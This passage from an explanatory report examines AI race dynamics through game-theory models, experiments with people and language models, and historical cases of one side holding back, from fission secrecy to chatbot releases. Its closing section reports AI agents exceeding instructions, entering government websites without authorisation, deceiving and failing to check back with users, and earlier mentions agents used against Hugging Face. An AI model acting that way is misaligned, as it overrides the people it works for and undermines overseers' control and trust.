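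Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for this kind of work in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software, better air filtration against disease, and tools for checking information. These avoid Critch's objection because they can help without any single group controlling the world. They protect against bad people as well as bad AI systems, and remain useful if the predictions about AI turn out to be wrong.

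Buterin's approach works best against a known type of attack by an attacker with limited abilities. He doubted that defensive technology alone would be enough against superintelligence. People disagree about whether even present systems help attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. So far in 2026, open-source software has also tended to adapt slowly.

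### Dividing a six-month lead

Suppose a developer is 26 weeks ahead and its new model can find 5,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers can repair 100 a week. The developer wants to spend the first ten weeks on safety work, such as testing the model's behaviour and building filters, before letting defenders use the model.

| Plan | Weeks of safety work | Weeks of repairs | Flaws repaired | Share of 5,000 |
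|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | 0 | 26 | 2,600 | 52% |
| Safety work, then repairs | 10 | 16 | 1,600 | 32% |
| The same, with a lead 13 weeks longer | 10 | 29 | 2,900 | 58% |
| The same 26-week lead, with repairs twice as fast | 10 | 16 | 3,200 | 64% |

In this example, doubling the speed of repairs helps more than adding three months to the lead, which is roughly what the chip rule might achieve against Moonshot. It also more than makes up for the ten weeks spent on safety work. Funding maintainers may therefore be one of the cheaper ways to make a lead more useful. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits for groups securing open-source software, but the shortage is mainly of people.

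The totals are too optimistic because they leave out the time users take to install repairs. If installing a repair takes four weeks, repairs released in the last four weeks come too late, and the plan with ten weeks of safety work protects users against 1,200 flaws instead of 1,600. The totals are also too pessimistic about risk, because sensible maintainers would start with the most dangerous flaws, and the first 1,600 repairs might then remove much more than 32% of the risk.

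The developer also doesn't know how long its lead will last. If a rival arrives after 13 weeks, ten weeks of safety work leave time for only 300 repairs, compared with 1,300 if defenders had started at once. A developer that saves its lead for a late pause runs the same risk, since the lead may be gone by then.

Much of the safety work can happen during the repairs, as it did during Glasswing. Access for a few vetted organisations does not require the filters that a public release does, so Anthropic could let them begin in April and spend the following weeks building Fable 5's safeguards. Tests of the model's own behaviour are harder to postpone, because an agent needs access to important software to repair it. A developer that skips those tests to save ten weeks could be giving a misaligned system access to the code that banks and hospitals run on.

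## If one developer holds back, do the others become more reckless?

A developer that uses its lead to work on safety takes a risk, because its rivals may cut corners to overtake it. They may instead feel less hurried and take more care themselves. Game theory is a way to work out what each player would do, given its aims and what it expects of the others. A combination of choices is called a Nash equilibrium when no player would be better off changing its choice alone.

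### Three games

Suppose two developers each choose between racing and holding back. Three classic games differ only in how a developer ranks the four possible outcomes. Below, 4 is a developer's best outcome and 1 its worst, and its rival ranks the outcomes the same way from its own position.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| The developer races alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
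| The developer holds back alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Best reply to a rival that holds back | Race | Hold back | Race |
| Best reply to a rival that races | Race | Race | Hold back |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival races whatever the developer does, so holding back may change who wins but not how the rival behaves. In the stag hunt, hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Here, one developer's restraint encourages the other to hold back too, as long as each trusts the other to keep to it. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. This is the only one of the three games in which holding back makes a rival more reckless, because a driver who sees the other swerve can safely keep going.

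### What developers would have to believe

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, showed how beliefs about catastrophe can move developers from one game to another. She starts with an ordinary arms race. Building costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance *d* that building AI destroys everything, which costs each player 10 units. On average, the payoffs are:

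- both hold back: 0
- build alone: −1 + 10(1 − *d*) − 10*d* = 9 − 20*d*
- hold back alone: −10, lost either to the rival or to the disaster
- both build: −1 − 10*d*

A developer does better by building when *d* is below 45% if its rival holds back, and when *d* is below 90% if its rival builds. The two are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is below 45% and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither gains by building, whatever the other does.

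Grace made up these payoffs for illustration, so the 45% threshold is not an estimate. That threshold falls quickly if the disaster is worse than losing the race. If the disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the stag hunt begins at a risk of about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because a developer that holds back is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival.

Chicken also requires that two developers racing each other be much more dangerous than one working alone. Suppose the disaster would be a loss of 30 units, and its chance is 10% if one developer builds at its own pace but 50% if both race. A developer then gets 5 from building alone, −12 from holding back while the other builds, and −16 if both race. Each developer would like to race and frighten the other into stopping, so a reputation for caution is a disadvantage.

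Whether others race also depends on what they think winning is worth. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticise the view that a country should race because the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the value of a joint race to 1, because it would raise several risks, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because dominating the world might take a far larger lead than anyone can keep when rivals can copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work. The gaps between today's developers are a few months, which fits that doubt, though a few months could matter much more if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

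These changes move the game only to the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. A developer now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in a footnote that a catastrophe may be worse than a rival's victory. If that made a joint race worse than losing, and racing was the better reply to a rival that holds back, the game would be chicken.

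Their main argument against racing is therefore that it makes rivals more likely to race by convincing them they have no choice. They argued in July 2025 that no AGI race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, talent moved freely and many leading models were open-weight. Some of that evidence is now out of date, but the claim about rivals' fears is plausible. Zhou Hongyi's alarm about Mythos, for example, was a response to an American company building a capability rather than giving one up.

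### A model of racing teams

Developers mostly decide how careful to be, and rarely face a plain choice between racing and stopping. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of how developers choose their level of care in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

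Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up must make up the gap in capability by being less careful, so its own safety must be just below *s* − gap. The runner-up can expect about

*s* − gap

from overtaking, and

*s* × (1 − *e*)

from letting the leader win. Overtaking is better only if *s* − gap > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > gap / *e*. The highest safety at which the runner-up has no reason to undercut the leader is therefore

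min(1, gap / *e*).

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. The leader has no reason to choose less, since its own expected payoff is *s*.

### Which developer quits

If three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.65, and enmity is 0.5, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. It can maintain a safety level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the runner-up has nothing to gain by trying to win.

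| Who quits | Gap between the top two remaining | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.30 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The leader | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| The runner-up | 0.35 | 0.7 | 30% |
| The third team | 0.30 | 0.6 | 40% |

When a developer quits on principle, the effect on the others depends on its rank. If the leader quits, the two remaining teams are closely matched, and each can win by being slightly less careful than the other. Both become more reckless, which can more than double the danger. If the runner-up quits, the leader faces less competition and takes more care, which can reduce the danger by a quarter.

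The leader also can't be as careful as it likes. If it insisted on a safety level of 0.8 whatever the others did, the runner-up could win with just under 0.5. The third team could then undercut the runner-up, and the two would drive each other down to 0.1, just as if the leader had quit. Reducing enmity works much better. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the leader could choose complete safety without setting off this decline.

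### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The figures below are calculated from their formulas, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 0.5.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
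| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows it is level with a rival knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while a team that doesn't know its position gains less, on average, from the same cut. Frontier developers publish test scores for their models, so their situation is closest to the bottom row of the table, except for whatever they are still testing in private.

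### Equally careful by nature

In the model, all teams are equally careful by nature and differ only in capability. They feel the same enmity toward each other, fear a disaster equally and agree on how likely one is. The risk after the leader quits is 90% even though its successor is no more reckless by nature, and a more reckless successor could raise it further. But if the leader were the reckless one, its quitting might make the world safer.

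The model also leaves out time. Teams choose once, and the winner builds its AI no matter who has quit. In reality, a leader that stopped might slow the followers that learn from its AI systems, and researchers could use the delay to make later systems safer. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that no team would consider a rival's victory worse than a disaster, though they mention that some teams might hate each other that much.

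Safety work can also help rivals, which the model leaves out. In one of Grace's own models, half of a developer's safety work carries over to its opponent, which puts everything into speed. A developer that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. An AI without proper safeguards has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even so, the developer does best by working entirely on safety, because making the opponent's AI half safe is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. This depends on the opponent using the work. If it does, a developer that drops out of the race but publishes its safety research may do some good, even if it was in the lead.

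### When self-interest favours a pause

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, losing to a rival can be as bad as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a disaster that can be far worse than losing. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If that happens, both states suffer a loss of *C*.

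When two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses but races if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other keeps racing. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

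A clear lead changes the outcome. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader's chance of winning drops to 62%, but it accepts this to avoid adding to the risk. The follower would have raced anyway, so the leader's pause improves the follower's chance of winning without changing its behaviour.

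A government that took human extinction seriously would surely put *C* above 9. Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving in that direction, and point to open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and one item, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, was revoked by his successor.

The model's greater weakness is that it includes only one disadvantage of pausing, a worse chance against a rival that races. If two equal states both pause, each still has a 50% chance of winning, without any danger. A real moratorium would delay new medicines, profits and military advantages, perhaps for many years. The thresholds therefore describe when a state is better off developing superintelligence carefully, and it would need a stronger reason to put off development altogether.

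### Firms that can watch each other

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit and can speed up, slow down and respond to each other at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, on a scale where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop its AI. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may happen that permanently ends both firms' profits.

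Racing makes a firm's own profits grow at rate *α* and shrinks its rival's at rate *β*, which is smaller. In the simplest version, the yearly risk of disaster is a constant *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety research. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) with no risk. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, but the risk reduces their expected value. With future profits discounted at rate *r*, the two choices are worth

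pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is worth more and firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. Between these limits, pacing and all-out racing are both equilibria, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

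Suppose, using invented growth rates, that *α* is 40% a year, *β* is 20%, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. The limits are then 10% and 20% a year. Two such firms would race even if they faced a 9% yearly risk of losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about harm to the public. Faster safety research has the same effect.

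Between the two limits, a leader that slows down may get either response. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races only until it draws level, and then both keep pace with safety research. In the racing equilibrium, the follower never slows down, so the leader gives up its advantage for a short period of safety. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which this costs the leader about 1.5% of the value of its future profits, a small loss that a firm that cares only about profit would still not accept.

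Expectations therefore matter, and public statements might help shift them. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. But a company can voice support without slowing down, and outsiders could not easily tell.

Fudenberg and Koh study that problem by adding a delay between building a model and releasing it. During the delay, a firm can race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. When the rival finds out, it can start racing too, but it can't undo the cheating firm's lead. A longer delay increases both the lead and the temptation to cheat.

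With the invented growth rates above and future profits discounted at 25% a year, pacing can survive a delay of up to about four years if the yearly risk is 15%, eight months if it is 11%, and four months if it is 10.5%. Real delays last weeks or months, so secrecy is most likely to break an arrangement that is only just worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay.

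This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information means more danger, but the teams in their model cannot respond to one another, so they learn only how close the race is. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use the information to detect a rival that departs from a shared pace. Publishing progress is therefore more likely to help if companies have a common limit to follow.

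This model also has gaps. In it, safety research moves at the same speed whatever the firms do, and a follower, however careless, adds no risk until it takes the lead.

### People in an imaginary race

Theory can predict what selfish and perfectly rational developers would do, but people often behave differently. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

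In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

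The table gives the average payoff in a nine-round race if each player sticks to one option, followed by what the participants actually chose.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

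Players who had to stick to one option would be in a stag hunt at the two higher risks. The experiment let players switch between rounds, which made the unsafe option more tempting. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chose it in one of nine rounds would beat a rival who always chose the safe option, with only a 10% chance of a setback and an average payoff of 99. This is a form of the undercutting in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and it may help explain why people kept choosing the unsafe option.

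Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would make safer choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but people did not. A separate test of each person's taste for gambling did not predict unsafe choices either. The group with a 10% maximum chose the unsafe option more often, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

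The clearest pattern was that players matched their opponents. If the opponent had chosen the unsafe option in the previous round, the odds that a player would choose it were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This suggests that restraint, like recklessness, may spread. But the data cannot show that one player's choice caused the other's, because both depend on what happened earlier in the race.

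The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but in the full analysis this was clearest when both players had just chosen the safe one. Even then, the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing again with new participants.

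Companies differ from these players in ways that could push the result in either direction. They have lawyers, regulators and reputations to think about, and they can talk to each other or stop altogether, while participants could do neither. They also risk far more than £2. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could also harm a careful rival that had lost. The matching pattern is the finding most likely to carry over to companies, because people have behaved similarly in many other repeated games.

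### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and compared 420 records of their play with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

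People and models with similar averages can still behave differently. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was in the race. People also differed much more from one another than most of the models did from one race to the next.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. With no personality specified, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in 20% of decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described its executive as having a strong taste for risk, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano, with no personality specified, chose the unsafe option about 85% of the time whatever its position. A few words in the instructions can therefore change whether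 a model takes more risks when it is behind.

It is also unclear how well such models understand the race. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs 17% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, changing the story around the game affected the model's choices only if P meant safe. Larger models may well do better, but sensible-looking moves do not prove that a model understands the game.

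These results are therefore weak evidence of how a company's managers would respond to a careful rival. They would matter more if a company let an AI model decide how much testing to do before a release. The company's caution might then depend on which model it used. In this game, the rate at which models chose the unsafe option ranged from about one round in six to five rounds in six.

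## What has happened when one side held back alone?

Models and experiments on racing have produced conflicting results on whether a careful party's rivals will copy it, ignore it or exploit it. Scientists, governments and companies have sometimes held back, or seriously considered it, while real rivals kept working. Three of the best-known cases concern weapons, and three concern AI.

### Keeping fission secret, 1939–1940

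In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, saw that each split might release more neutrons, which could split further atoms in a chain reaction. He feared that Germany would use this to build a bomb. On 2 February 1939, before anyone had found the extra neutrons, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject.

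Within about six weeks, Joliot-Curie's team and two groups in New York, including Szilard's, had detected the neutrons. The French published first, on 18 March. Szilard and his friends asked an American journal to hold their papers and tried again to persuade the French to withhold theirs. Joliot-Curie refused in early April. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), one reason was that the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. Szilard thought that work was harmless. But once the French had refused, he could not keep his colleagues silent, and the American papers appeared too.

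On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is nearer 2.5, but either would make a chain reaction plausible. By the end of the month, two groups of German scientists had alerted their government. Szilard's first attempt had lasted less than three months before a single refusal ended it. Even if Joliot-Curie had agreed, the delay would probably have been short, because German chemists had made the original discovery and looking for extra neutrons was an obvious next step.

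A second attempt, in 1940, went better. Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurement of how few neutrons graphite absorbs. That June, two physicists in California published the discovery of element 93, which dismayed the British. The physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Most authors agreed to wait until after the war to publish.

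The silence about graphite may have mattered. In 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and got a figure that was much too high, probably because his graphite was impure. The German project turned to heavy water, which came from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. Publishing Fermi's figure might have exposed the mistake. But another German physicist seems to have identified the impurities without it, and the army may have chosen heavy water because it judged purer graphite too expensive. Germany also gave its bomb project little money after 1942, so the project would probably have failed even with good graphite.

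Rivals could also learn from the silence. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and told Stalin in a letter. The letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already sent home British reports on the subject.

Szilard wanted to limit who had knowledge about the bomb, much as Anthropic later limited who could use Mythos Preview. He was not asking his own side to give up the bomb, and in August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt to urge the United States to look into it.

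### The hydrogen bomb that the United States might not have built

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Some American scientists and officials responded by calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times more powerful than the atomic bomb alone. The US Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, discussed the idea in late October.

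All eight committee members present advised against the programme. Six wanted the United States to commit not to build the weapon, and hoped to set an example by limiting "the totality of war". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but preferred a conditional commitment. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. The committee also argued that the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs if the Soviet Union built the new weapon first.

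President Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950, so nobody knows how the Soviet Union would have responded. The argument about what would have happened is based on the dates of the actual tests.

| Date | Test | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | First full-scale American hydrogen bomb | 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet bomb using some fusion, with a design that could not grow much larger | 0.4 megatons |
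| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet bomb with the more powerful two-stage design | 1.6 megatons |

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited until the 1953 Soviet test before starting its own hydrogen bomb programme. In the worst case he considered plausible, the Soviet Union would have tested its large bomb when it did, and the American one would have followed soon after. He expected that the Soviet programme would have moved more slowly without an American bomb to catch up with.

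The dates allow a rough check of his worst case. The American programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test. If it had started in August 1953 and taken as long, the United States would have tested its bomb around May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. During those months it would have had more than 2,000 atomic weapons, against about 200 on the Soviet side. One design, tested in 1952, needed no fusion and was over thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

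Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb since 1948, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and would not have given it up. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and pressed on either way. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside, but not Stalin's private reasoning. His view is also less useful for predicting what Stalin's and Beria's successors would have done, since Stalin died in March 1953 and Beria fell from power that summer.

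Sakharov and York could both be right, because York's worst case already assumes that the Soviet Union would not hold back. York's argument depends on how much harm a rival could do with a lead of a few months. He thought a rival could do very little, because a country with thousands of atomic bombs could still destroy its attacker. That would not reassure anyone who thought even a brief Soviet monopoly would let Stalin's successors force concessions over Berlin. The argument would also fail for a weapon that could disarm the other side in a single attack.

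### Giving up biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Officials thought the weapons were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country that could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. They also worried, as Joy later emphasised, that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make them. For these reasons the government, unlike the advisers of 1949, did not need to hope that others would follow.

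The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty banned developing or possessing biological weapons but provided for no inspections. In the following years the Soviet government greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation it set up around 1973. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on Soviet biological weapons, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

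The outside world learned of this slowly. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992, after Soviet scientists had violated the treaty for most of two decades.

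There is little evidence that the Soviet Union expanded its programme to exploit American weakness. The programme dated from the 1920s, and it grew in the 1970s largely because leading biologists convinced the government that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapon possible. Their argument would have been just as true if the Americans had continued their own programme.

Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff suggested that US intelligence had added to this doubt by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret American weapons programme. If he is right, part of the Soviet expansion was a response to a programme that did not exist, and more convincing evidence of restraint might have limited it.

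The United States does not seem to have suffered for its decision. No one is known to have used Soviet biological weapons in a war, and American nuclear weapons continued to deter a large attack. This supports the officials' view that the weapons were not worth having, but not the idea that the treaty could stop a determined cheat. An American programme would probably not have stopped the Soviet one either, and it would have produced more knowledge for others to steal.

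### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a text from its opening lines. The company published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It called this an experiment in responsible publication, and hoped to give others time to study the risks and discuss what AI researchers should publish. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

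Other developers went ahead with similar models. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model the same size as GPT-2 that could both write and detect fake news articles. In August, the chip company Nvidia announced a model more than five times as large but did not publish its weights. The same month, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of GPT-2 that they had trained with about $50,000 of free computing time from Google, so OpenAI's lead over anyone with a modest budget had lasted about six months. In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2.

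Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy of GPT-2 partly to show that withholding the model no longer protected anyone. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to replicate GPT-2 and planned to release the result, but decided not to after speaking to OpenAI and others. He agreed that careful publication was a habit worth establishing, even if this model was not very dangerous.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, since comparable models had been available for at least two months by then without causing a noticeable wave of abuse. The lack of evidence of misuse therefore doesn't prove that the staged release worked. OpenAI did use the delay to work on detecting the model's text. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Irene Solaiman and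 colleagues reported that their detector could recognise the full model's text about 95% of the time, which they thought was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

### The chatbots before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, Meena, by January 2020, and presented its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of the chatbot's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public try it. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023) that executives refused, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google also had a search business to protect, which a chatbot that invented facts could have damaged. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released a chatbot to the public in September 2022.

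Anthropic held back for reasons closer to those in the racing models. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, a week after Anthropic released Claude. Google had held back for almost two years after presenting its LaMDA model, and Anthropic had held back Claude for about a year. Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022. That November, it withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days of complaints about false answers.

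Anthropic held back its chatbot, but this did not calm its closest rival, OpenAI, which apparently knew little about the decision. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, 2023) reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing a rumour that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. The rumour was true, but OpenAI might have felt less hurried if it had known and believed that Anthropic was holding the chatbot back. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release a chatbot anyway.

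Within weeks of a rival's success, Google became less careful itself and dropped a restriction it had kept for years. In January 2023, Nico Grant of the New York Times described an internal presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. The next month, an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

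Google's caution probably delayed the start of the public race, because a company with its resources could have released a chatbot in 2021. But Google withheld only the product. It had already published much of the research, including the 2017 paper on the transformer, the kind of neural network ChatGPT uses, so OpenAI could build a better model than LaMDA without having LaMDA's weights.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026

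OpenAI had paused training twice before its most recent decision to hold back. It explained the first pause on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI restarted the largest paused training run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, and released GPT-6 Astra in September. Later that month it paused training of its most advanced models again because its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

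On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent, but also more likely to do things nobody had authorised. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it also showed high levels of deception and failed to check back with users for directions.

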